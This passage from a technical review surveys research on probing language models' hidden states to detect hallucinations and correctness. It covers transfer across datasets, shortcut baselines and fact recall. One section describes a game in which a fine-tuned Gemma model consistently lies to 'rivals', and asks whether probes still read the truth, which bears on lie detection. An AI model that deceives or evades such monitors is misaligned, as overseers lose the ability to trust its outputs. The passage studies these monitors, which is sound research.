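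Azizian and colleagues compare the probes' directions using the cosine, which is 1 if two directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets. Probes with a higher cosine transferred better, but the correlation was 0.59, so the cosine accounts for only about 35% of the variation in transfer.

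They also trained sparse probes, in which most weights are zero, and compared which of the 3,584 numbers in the hidden state each probe used. Pairs of tasks with good transfer shared more than 30% of these numbers, while most other pairs shared less than 15%.

### Why a low cosine is weak evidence

Calling directions "orthogonal" when their cosines reach 0.5 overstates how unrelated they are. In 3,584 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine between about −0.03 and 0.03 in 95% of cases, so even a cosine of 0.3 is about 18 standard deviations above the mean of zero.

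Two probes can detect the same thing even when their cosine is near 0. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers. The first is 10 for right answers and −10 for wrong ones, while the other two vary by only about 0.1 and carry no information. One probe has the weights (1, 5, 0) and another has (1, 0, 5), so their cosine is 1/26, or about 0.04. But both probes give right answers a score of about 10 and wrong ones about −10, with a variation of only about 0.5. The large weights are on numbers that hardly vary, so they determine the cosine but barely affect the scores. A similarity measure that accounts for how much the hidden states vary along each direction is therefore a better guide to transfer.

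A probe has thousands of weights and is trained on only a few thousand examples, so many of the weights are poorly determined. Sampling noise lowers the cosine between probes further. If each estimated direction is the true direction plus random noise of equal length, two independent estimates of the same direction have a cosine of about 0.5. The useful reference point is therefore the cosine between probes trained on separate halves of one dataset, rather than 1.

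Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found this kind of instability within single datasets, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the numbers in the hidden state by their importance to a sparse probe, and only 4 of the top 20 were the same when they trained the probe on different parts of the same data. Yet 100 numbers chosen at random gave an AUROC of 0.84. When a signal is spread this widely, sparse probes can pick different numbers to detect the same thing. This overlap is not directly comparable with the overlap Azizian and colleagues measured between pairs of tasks, but it makes their figure of below 15% much less striking.

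Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gives a causal example, although it concerns refusals and not correctness. He used three methods to estimate the direction that separates refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B. The three estimates were between 50° and 81° apart (a cosine of 0.16 at the widest), yet adding any of them to the hidden state made the model open with a refusal on most questions it had been answering wrongly.

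Similar doubts apply to *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), which used only 50 questions per dataset, few enough that noise could strongly affect the results. The paper computed a direction for each of three multiple-choice datasets by averaging the difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers. The datasets were ARC-Challenge (school science), the biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the cosine between any two directions was below 0.15, but in Gemma-2-2B the directions partly aligned.

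Armstrong and colleagues attribute the ARC direction's failure on TruthfulQA to the low cosines. But the ARC direction did transfer to related MMLU subjects, where using it to choose answers was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than using the model's own probabilities. If a cosine below 0.15 prevented transfer to TruthfulQA, it should also have prevented transfer to MMLU.

Azizian and colleagues have better evidence that does not rely on the cosine. They used labelled answers from a seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the probe directions from six others. This combined probe did worse than one trained on the seventh task without that restriction, so the best probe for a task uses information that the other six directions leave out. That is compatible with a shared signal plus features specific to each task.

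They also found that adding up the seven probes' weights worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets. This rules out strong conflict between the probes. They take it as a sign of orthogonality, because overlapping directions would interfere with one another. However, directions that point the same way reinforce one another when added, so the result cannot show whether the probes are independent or in agreement.

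### More plausible errors

The datasets considered so far contain very different kinds of wrong answers. Servedio and colleagues kept Azaria and Mitchell's probe design but changed the false sentences. For each true sentence, they listed the alternative values, such as other countries for a city, and used the model they planned to probe to compute how predictable each resulting sentence was. They kept only false sentences that were at least nearly as predictable as the true one, and sampled from the most predictable of these. They also dropped a fact if its true version was not among the most predictable 10% of candidates, assuming that the model did not know it.

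The table compares the accuracy of probes on Llama 2-7b at layer 16. The probes in both columns were trained on the original sentences about the other topics.

| Held-out topic | Original test sentences | More plausible test sentences | Number of new sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 674 |
| Inventions | 0.88 | 0.79 | 336 |
| Chemical elements | 0.70 | 0.68 | 118 |
| Animals | 0.79 | 0.58 | 116 |
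| Companies | 0.87 | 0.78 | 326 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.74 | |

The probe kept most of its ability, which counts against the idea that it had only learned to spot absurd sentences. In OPT-6.7b, the average at layer 20 fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training on the new sentences raised Llama's average only to 0.77. The animal figures are uncertain because the test set is small, but a 20-point fall is too large to be chance alone. Odd sentences about flying zebras probably contributed a lot to the original score for that topic.

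Probe accuracy fell sharply when Servedio and colleagues switched to sentences the models had written themselves. These included the trivia answers, such as "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". They also built similar sets from TruthfulQA and SQuAD, again keeping only questions that the model got right about half the time. On TruthfulQA, probes trained on one random half and tested on the other had accuracies between 0.48 and 0.54. On SQuAD, the range was 0.40 to 0.56.

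The training and test sentences came from the same source, so poor transfer cannot explain the TruthfulQA result. Either the hidden states held little information about which sentences were true, or the probe had too few examples to learn it. OPT-6.7b produced only 331 TruthfulQA sentences, which left about 165 to train a neural network with thousands of inputs.

On the same benchmark, Lee and colleagues report AUROCs of about 0.94 with logistic regression. Armstrong and colleagues' method, trained on 50 TruthfulQA questions, picked the right option 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for the model's own probabilities. Both groups used the answers supplied with the benchmark, whereas Servedio and colleagues used sentences sampled from the model. The studies also used different models and probes, so the source of the wrong answers may not explain the whole gap. But an AUROC near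 0.94 on supplied answers does not predict how well a probe will catch a model's own mistakes.

Servedio and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with the gains Orgad and colleagues made by choosing among 30 answers, since both involve questions that a model sometimes gets right, but the two studies differ in several ways. Orgad and colleagues probed the exact answer in its original context after the question, with up to 10,000 training examples per dataset. Servedio and colleagues probed the last token of a sentence without its question, with about 5,000 sentences from each model, and used older models.

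### Transfer in newer experiments

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tried to improve the linear probe by inserting a few trainable vectors into the model's input while keeping the model's own weights fixed. They used Gemma3 12B's answers to questions from TriviaQA, GSM8K, and MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions), training on two datasets and testing on the third. The table gives the AUROCs.

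| Test dataset | Linear probe | Probe with trainable input vectors |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.516 |

For comparison, linear probes on Qwen3-8B reached 0.70 to 0.78 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Mrykhin and Malykh do not give the corresponding scores for Gemma, so part of the drop could come from the change of model. But the MedQA results are close to chance, and the extra vectors made transfer to maths worse.

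Kazei tested less demanding transfers, using TriviaQA, PopQA (another set of short factual questions) and his own ConfabQA, which contains 784 factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema. His probes read the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the model's answer would be correct. He measured each probe by its margin over a classifier that always predicts the more common grade.

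A probe on Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its margin over chance when tested on a dataset it had not been trained on, but the margins for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B collapsed. If half the answers are correct, a probe with 75% accuracy on its own dataset has a margin of 25 points, and keeping 81% of that would give an accuracy of about 70% on the new dataset.

Model size does not seem to be the reason. Within a dataset, the probe's margin over a classifier that sees only features of the question differed by less than two points between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Llama's margin was 21 to 25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA, while Qwen's was roughly 4 on one and 10 on the other, so Qwen had much less signal to transfer. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such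 step. This training might have strengthened Llama's signal, but three models are too few to establish that. He also had only 800 questions per external dataset for Llama, against about 2,200 for the others, and used Qwen3-1.7B to grade all the answers, including Llama's.

### Task, format or model?

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect transfer.

| Source | Models in the transfer test | Datasets | What the probe judges | Where transfer worked |
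|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | four, 7B to 8B | ten | the model's answers | between similar skills |
| Azizian and colleagues | three, up to 8B | seven | the model's answers | mainly between general factual datasets |
| Armstrong and colleagues | up to five, 1B to 8B | three | supplied answers | from ARC to MMLU |
| Kazei | three, 1.7B to 3B | three | answers not yet written | between factual datasets, in Llama only |
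| Mrykhin and Malykh | one, 12B | three | the model's answers | weakly, to TriviaQA |

Task similarity explains much of whether these probes transfer. In both of the larger comparisons, probes for factual questions transferred to other factual questions. But a shared skill is evidently not enough, because all three of Kazei's datasets consist of short factual questions and the probes still failed to transfer in two of his three models. His result also shows that transfer can depend on the model even when the datasets and the probe stay the same.

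Task and format are harder to separate because they usually change together. Mrykhin and Malykh used trivia questions with short answers, maths problems with step-by-step solutions and multiple-choice medical questions. They name answer format as a likely cause of the poor transfer.

Format can also give a probe a shortcut, especially when it reads the exact answer and only a few answers are possible. Suppose a model labels 100 positive film reviews correctly but also calls 40 of 100 negative ones positive. Every "negative" answer is then right, but only 71% of the "positive" answers are. A probe that only detects the word "negative" would have an AUROC of 0.69 on this task but would be useless for trivia. Orgad and colleagues' inference dataset, which has three possible labels, may contain a similar shortcut. On that dataset, the average probability Mistral-7b gave to the answer's tokens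 had an AUROC of 0.02, which means it was nearly always higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This is hard to attribute to the model's confidence.

Armstrong and colleagues come closest to holding the format fixed. All three of their datasets are multiple-choice, and they put every candidate answer into the same short template. The ARC direction still failed on TruthfulQA, so text layout cannot fully explain the failure. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are often popular misconceptions. If the direction partly measured how familiar an answer is, it would help on school science and mislead on TruthfulQA, as we would expect if the probe detected recalled associations. Armstrong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

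In a final experiment, Mrykhin and Malykh kept the dataset the same but changed the model that wrote the answers. They trained probes on three sizes of Qwen3 and on Gemma3 12B, each with its own model's trivia answers, and then tested them on the other models' answers. Each probe generally did best on its own model's answers. But for any given model's answers, the best probe was typically the one trained on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, even when a smaller model had written them. Changing the model that wrote the answers therefore reduced performance much less than changing the dataset. The result also means that an answer probe need not rely on a trace of how the model arrived at its answer. Much of what it detects can also be detected in another model that only reads the text, as with a statement probe.

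## Can a probe score well without reading what the model knows?

If a probe on one model can predict another model's errors, part of its success must come from information available without looking inside the second model. The probe may have memorized parts of its training data, or the questions may indicate which answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers can check for both by giving the same task to a classifier without access to the model's knowledge.

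### Memorizing the training labels

A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 hidden states. Marks and Tegmark's dataset about cities has only 1,496 sentences, so a probe could classify every training sentence correctly even if the labels were random. Researchers therefore score probes on sentences held out from training.

A probe can score well on held-out sentences by memorizing labels for individual words, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from its hidden state. For comparison, they built a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog", for example, might always have label 7. A language model would not have learned these random labels in training,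 so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. This also works on new sentences, because most of their words appeared in the probe's training sentences.

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose two probes both label 97% of parts of speech correctly, but one gets 92% of the control task's random labels right and the other gets 70%. Their selectivities are 5 and 27 percentage points. The first probe could have memorized each word's part of speech, so its 97% accuracy is weak evidence that the hidden states represent parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that commonly used probes had low selectivity on ELMo, an early language model. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at labeling parts of speech than probes on its second layer, but much less selective.

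Datasets for truthfulness probes repeat names and answers. If a model mentions the same nonexistent product in 20 answers and some of those answers are in the probe's training set, the probe can flag the rest as false by detecting the name.

### When the topic predicts the error

A probe can also do well by learning which kinds of question a model gets wrong. For example, a model might answer equal numbers of history and science questions but make far more mistakes on history.

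| Topic | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| History | 10 | 90 |
| Science | 90 | 10 |

A probe that detects only the topic gives every science answer the same high score and every history answer the same low score. To find its AUROC, pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random:

- The right answer is from science and the wrong one from history with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probe ranks these pairs correctly.
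- Both answers are from the same topic with probability 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. These pairs are ties, so they add half of 0.18, or 0.09.
- The right answer is from history and the wrong one from science with probability 0.01. The probe ranks these pairs in the wrong order.

The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. On a dataset of only history questions, with the same model and probe, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. If the error rates were swapped, so that the model was good at history and bad at science, the same probe's AUROC would be 0.10.

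Mixing topics can also hide a real signal. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, gave Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct right and wrong numerical answers to questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. They did not train a probe. One of their measures, the "hidden score", rises as the hidden states of all the tokens in a response become more spread out. For the largest errors, its AUROC was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on history and 0.53 on counting, but only 0.57 on all three together. The scores differed more between topics than between right and wrong answers.

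To correct for this, Yeats and colleagues changed the number in each response by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction and measured how far the original score was from the average score of the six altered versions. On the mixed dataset, this raised the AUROC for the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96. The uncorrected AUROC for these errors was only 0.66 on history alone and 0.51 on counting alone, so the correction must remove more than differences between topics. The method needs plausible alternative answers, which are easy to generate for numbers but harder for names or explanations.

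### Separating the question from the model

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to measure how much of a probe's score comes from the question. Their probes read the hidden state when the model starts its answer and predict whether the answer will be right. Seo and colleagues divide the information in that hidden state into two parts. Question-side information, such as the topic and format, is the same for every model that reads the question. Model-side information is specific to one model, such as whether it has the required fact and how confident it is.

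Researchers have described three main shortcuts that use only information from the question. One comes from incomplete answer keys. ParaRel, a dataset of factual prompts, lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" is right, but the answer key marks it wrong. A probe can therefore learn to predict errors for all questions about people's fields of work.

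Another shortcut is the topic, as in the history and science example. LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on ParaRel varied widely between topics and was often close to 0 or 1. The last shortcut is the question's format. On Mintaka, a dataset of general-knowledge questions, the model got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but 40% of questions that ask for a number.

Removing every such shortcut by hand is impractical, so Seo and colleagues estimate their combined effect:

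1. They give each question to a sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers. It has only 22.7 million parameters, so they assume it knows few facts.
2. They train a classifier to predict from those numbers whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer the question correctly.
3. They call this classifier's score the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE.
4. They subtract the AQE from the score of a probe on LLaMA-3-8B's own hidden states, and treat the difference as the model-side contribution.

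The AQE, measured as AUROC, was 0.83 on ParaRel and between 0.67 and 0.70 on five other datasets, so a classifier with no access to the model could predict many of its errors. The table compares these scores with the probes' scores. The Explain dataset, which Seo and colleagues built, consists of requests to explain a named subject.

| Test questions | Probe | Question only (AQE) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
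| ParaRel, topics seen in training | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, new topics, no yes-or-no or number questions | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Explain, original | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

On new ParaRel topics, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.18 and the question-only classifier's by 0.25. AUROC fell similarly for a 70-billion-parameter model, from 0.90 to 0.69. We would expect such drops if the probe had relied heavily on the topic, so the failed transfer need not mean that the model represents its knowledge differently across topics.

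On ParaRel, a much simpler signal held up better than the probe when the topics changed. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This confidence score had an AUROC of only 0.69 on the original questions, far below the probe, but 0.73 on new topics, slightly above the probe. Averaged probabilities can carry little information about the topic, which may be why the score did not depend on it. On Explain, the probe was still better on new topics.

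### Do the two contributions add?

The subtraction assumes that the scores from the two kinds of information add up to the probe's score:

A(question and model) ≈ A(question) + A(model)

This cannot be literally true for AUROC. A useless classifier has an AUROC of 0.5, so the scores of two useless classifiers would add up to 1, a perfect score. Measuring each AUROC as its distance from 0.5 would fix this, but two other problems would remain.

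Information about the question and information about what the model knows can overlap. Suppose a model gets every science question right and every history question wrong, and its hidden states also record whether it recalled the answer. A topic classifier and a probe for recall would both have an AUROC of 1. The difference between their scores would be 0 even though the probe reads what the model knows, because subtraction counts any information the two share as information about the question.

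The difference also depends on how well the question-only classifier scores. In the earlier example, the topic alone gives an AUROC of 0.90, so even a perfect probe can add only 0.10. On history questions alone, where the topic gives an AUROC of 0.50, the same probe adds 0.50.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a measure that allows for this. It compares the probe with a floor, which is the score a classifier can reach from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best possible score:

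share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

We can apply this to Seo and colleagues' results, with the AQE as the floor and 1 as the ceiling. On ParaRel, the probe closes 35% of the gap on the original questions and 30% on new topics. On Mintaka, it closes 31% and 29%. Seo and colleagues interpret the larger differences on their revised datasets as a sign that probes use more model-side information once the shortcuts are gone. These shares suggest that on ParaRel and Mintaka, the contribution of that information stays about the same and only the room for improvement grows. On Explain, the share falls from 50% to 17%, so when the probe moves to new topics there, it loses more than the shortcuts that the encoder can detect.

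The AQE also depends on the encoder. A small encoder may miss features of a question that a larger model represents, and the subtraction then leaves their effect in the estimate of the model's self-knowledge. But even a small encoder may have learned which names are famous, and models tend to know more about famous things. Seo and colleagues count fame as question-side information, although it predicts success because it correlates with what the model knows.

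### What the wording gives away

Garg also computed floors for Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, with classifiers that used only short sequences of words and letters from each statement and no language model.

For most of the datasets, the wording revealed little about whether a sentence was true. The best classifier's accuracy was 0.46 on cities and 0.53 on companies, where guessing gives about 0.5. But it was 0.99 on "larger than" sentences and 0.97 on "smaller than" sentences. A sentence that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is nearly always true, so a classifier can do well by learning which number words tend to come first. A probe's score of 0.99 when trained and tested on such sentences is therefore almost no evidence about the model.

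Transfer between datasets is the more important comparison. Garg trained each wording classifier on the same datasets as Marks and Tegmark's probe and tested it on the same new dataset. The probes in the table use the difference of averages.

| Training data | Test data | Wording only | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
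| Cities and their negations | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top two rows, the wording doesn't help predict the labels, yet the probes are almost perfect. On translations, the probe trained on number comparisons closes (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 94% of the gap to a perfect score. These results rule out shortcuts that a classifier can learn from the wording, but not recalled associations or a preference for probable text, because the model learned the link between "silla" and "chair" in its own training, not from the probe's dataset.

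The bottom two rows show how a cue can reverse. If a classifier learns that high numbers come first in true "larger than" sentences, it will be wrong about every "smaller than" sentence. The LLaMA-2-13B probe did almost as badly, so it may have learned a similar cue. Garg attributes the score of 0.35 on the negated cities to memorization. The dataset repeats the original sentences with "not" inserted, so each memorized city-country pair gives the wrong label. A simpler linear classifier, which had memorized less, scored 0.47.

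The LLaMA-2-70B probe scored 0.37 on negated cities, close to the score of the classifier that memorized pairs. But the probe could have been reading the model's association between a city and its country, which is also misleading on negated statements. Comparing a probe with a simple baseline can show that its score needs no special explanation, but a similar score doesn't prove that both use the same cue.

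### Probes on another model's hidden states

Another language model of similar size is a stronger baseline than a small encoder. It can represent difficult features of a question, but it has no access to the hidden states of the model that answers. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on another model's, both trained to predict the first model's errors. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three factual datasets and two sets of maths problems. The probes read the last token of the question, before the model answers.

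On the full test sets, probes on another model's hidden states predicted Llama's and Qwen's errors about as well as probes on their own. The same was true for Gemma on maths. On factual questions, Gemma's own hidden states predicted its errors better than the other models' did, but they were usually also the best source for predicting the other models' errors, so Gemma may simply represent the questions better.

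Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the comparison hid real differences because models tend to fail on the same questions. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. If Gemma's hidden states contain information about whether Gemma will succeed, that information usually predicts Llama's success too. The researchers therefore scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

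On these questions, a model's own hidden states had a consistent advantage over the other model's on factual datasets. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and began to grow at about layer 10 to 15, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. There was no such advantage on maths, and the other model's hidden states were often better on GSM1K, a set of school-level problems.

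The advantage on factual questions was small. For the three original models, the gain in AUROC averaged across layers was between 0.015 and 0.034 in a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model as an alternative source. On TriviaQA, Gemma's gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the gap between the best other probe and a perfect score. This implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the other probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. The same calculation gives about 0.50 for Llama's own probe and 0.57 for Qwen's. Gains reached 0.08 at the best layers, but the scores were still below 0.60.

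The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. The two models always have opposite results on the selected questions, so any sign in Gemma's hidden states that Gemma will succeed points to the wrong prediction for Llama. Part of the gap may therefore come from the other probe being misled. Even so, the hidden states must contain some information specific to one model, because a representation of the question alone could not mislead the other probe. But the probes detect very little of this information on questions where the models differ.

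In another experiment, Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of the names and nouns in it. The model read a sentence like "This text discusses Abraham Lincoln and Kentucky", and a probe predicted whether it would answer the original question correctly. These probes kept 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and 54% on Mintaka. On GSM1K they did no better than chance. Much of the signal on factual questions therefore comes from which names and nouns a question mentions, rather than what it asks about them. That signal could reflect how much the model knows about Lincoln, for example, or only which names tend to appear in difficult questions.

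### What the output already shows

The baselines so far leave out the model's answer, but a fair comparison for an answer probe should also include the answer's text and the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a classifier from five sources: the question, the answer itself, the answer's length and format, the text of the response, and the model's probabilities and consistency over repeated samples. They then measured how much a hidden-state probe added to this classifier.

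Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each performed two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model had to give the catalogue number of a software weakness or attack technique, and a response counted as an error if it contained a number not in the catalogue. In the multiple-choice task, the model chose one of four answers. The table gives the AUROCs for detecting errors.

| Model and task | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
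|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The probe on its own scored highest on Qwen's recall task, with an AUROC of 0.944, but this was also the task where it added least. A classifier given only the catalogue numbers reached 0.983. The main split allowed the same number to appear in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could memorize which numbers were invented. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure this kind of memorization.

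The recall task also counts an answer as right if it names a real weakness, even the wrong one, so the task tests whether a catalogue number exists more than whether the answer is true.

Part of the gain from Llama's hidden states on multiple choice came from an incomplete output-only baseline. Llama usually explained its choice, but the baseline originally included only the chosen option. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the baseline's AUROC rose to 0.769 and the gain from hidden states fell to 0.039. Qwen mostly answered with only a letter, and its gain hardly changed.

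The large difference between the tasks also shrinks if we divide each gain by the room for improvement, which makes hidden states about equally useful on both. They closed about 14% of the remaining gap on recall for both models. On multiple choice, they closed about 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama with its full response included.

A small gain means that most of the useful information about errors is already in the model's output, where it is available without a probe. The hidden states may still contain a lot of this information, and the two should overlap because the model computes its output probabilities from its hidden states.

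### Labels that cannot tell two targets apart

A probe can beat all these baselines and still detect something other than truth. If two features agree on every training item, the labels cannot determine which one the probe learns.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, and someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite number.

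| Who asks | Secret number | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With an ally, the secret number and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these trials will be the same whether they are labelled by truth or by the required answer. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so every pair that the probe ranks correctly for one target is in the wrong order for the other. The probe's AUROCs for the two targets must therefore add up to 1.

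The experiment used a version of Gemma-2-9B that had been rewarded in training for following these rules and that lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, while probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. The hidden states therefore still contained the secret number, although training a probe only on honest answers made the truth look inverted. The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, but more ally trials would not have separated the two labels.

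Training on ally trials did not invert the probe in two other models, versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. These models gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret number was, and their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.97 for truth on rival trials. The training labels were equally ambiguous in every case, but which target the probe tracked depended on the model.

Testing on more held-out ally trials would not reveal the difference. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B played the game under different system prompts. Two probes were tested under one of these prompts, one trained with that prompt and one with another. Both labelled every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.08 and the other 0.99.

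Methods that use no labels have a similar problem. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes each question in two versions, one answered "yes" and the other "no". It trains a probe whose outputs for the two, p₁ and p₂, make this quantity as small as possible:

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is 0 when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term is 0 when either output is 0, which rules out the uninformative solution of 0.5 for both.

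*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the question can satisfy both conditions. For example, a probe could output p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 if the question mentions a river, and the reverse if it does not. Both terms are then 0 for every question, which is the best possible result, but the outputs carry no information about the right answer. When Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words at random to film reviews, the method often learned to detect which word was present instead of whether the review was positive.

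Conflict cases, on which the candidate targets disagree, can show which target a probe follows, but researchers need to score them separately from the other test items. If only 2% of the items are conflict cases, a probe that always follows the wrong target is still 98% accurate overall. Training on conflict cases requires labelled examples of them. For a lie detector, those are examples of the model lying, which a developer may not have.

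Conflict cases can also distinguish only between targets that differ in those cases. Rival trials distinguish the secret number from the required answer, but not from a copy of the number in the prompt. *The Truth Was Never Gone* therefore includes a harder version of the game in which the model must infer the secret number. For example, the prompt might give the lengths of two queues and say that the number is 1 if the first is shorter. In Gemma-2-9B, a mixed probe could read a stated number by layer 4. For an inferred number, a new mixed probe was no better than guessing until after layer 16, but then reached an AUROC of 1.000, so it was not just reading a copy from the prompt. But mixed probes trained on stated numbers had AUROCs as low as 0.28 when tested on inferred ones without retraining. Training on both allies and rivals separated the truth from the required answer, but it did not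 produce a probe that worked on both versions of the game.

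## Do hidden states show that a fact is being recalled rather than that it is true?

A model that has learned nothing about a person can only guess the name of that person's father. But even if it has learned a lot about the person, it can answer wrongly by retrieving something it strongly associates with them that doesn't answer the question. Such retrieval errors are naturally occurring cases in which recall and truth conflict. A truth probe should flag them, while a probe that detects only whether the model is retrieving stored information should score them like correct answers.

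### How a model retrieves a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how a model completes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Here "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" expresses the relation, and "Apple" is the attribute. They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each. The process has three main steps:

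1. **Enrichment.** In the early layers, the small networks that process each token separately, called MLPs, add information about the subject to the hidden state of its last token.
2. **Attention.** In the middle and upper layers, the last token of the prompt attends to the subject and takes in some of this information.
3. **Extraction.** The model selects the attribute that fits the relation and outputs it.

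Geva and colleagues divide the steps slightly differently. In their middle step, the relation reaches the last token before the subject's information does. Attention then moves and extracts the attribute in one operation.

One study of enrichment converted the subject's hidden state into a ranking of possible next tokens, as the model does after its last layer. In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

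They tested the attention step by preventing the last token from attending to the subject in a few neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. To study extraction, they examined what each attention layer added to the last token. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer was the top-ranked token in at least one of these additions. In the subject's own hidden state, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention must do more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute.

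The Wikipedia measure counts words near the subject's name, whether or not they describe the subject correctly. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The enriched hidden state contains associations, some of them misleading, and a correct answer depends on extracting the right one. Geva and colleagues analysed only correct answers, so their experiments cannot show whether wrong answers arise in the same way.

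The first step may also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-style models but finds that Qwen models rely more on attention to store facts.

### One association, two answers

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, extended the analysis to wrong answers. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. It can use the same association to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong, since he was born in Honolulu. (Obama actually studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught in Chicago, so "taught in" would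 be a better example.)

They call the wrong birthplace an associated hallucination because it depends strongly on what the model has learned about the subject. An unassociated hallucination depends little on the subject. For example, a model that knows nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston might say she was born in Portland. If hidden states mainly reflect recall, they should be similar for associated hallucinations and correct answers, and different only for unassociated hallucinations.

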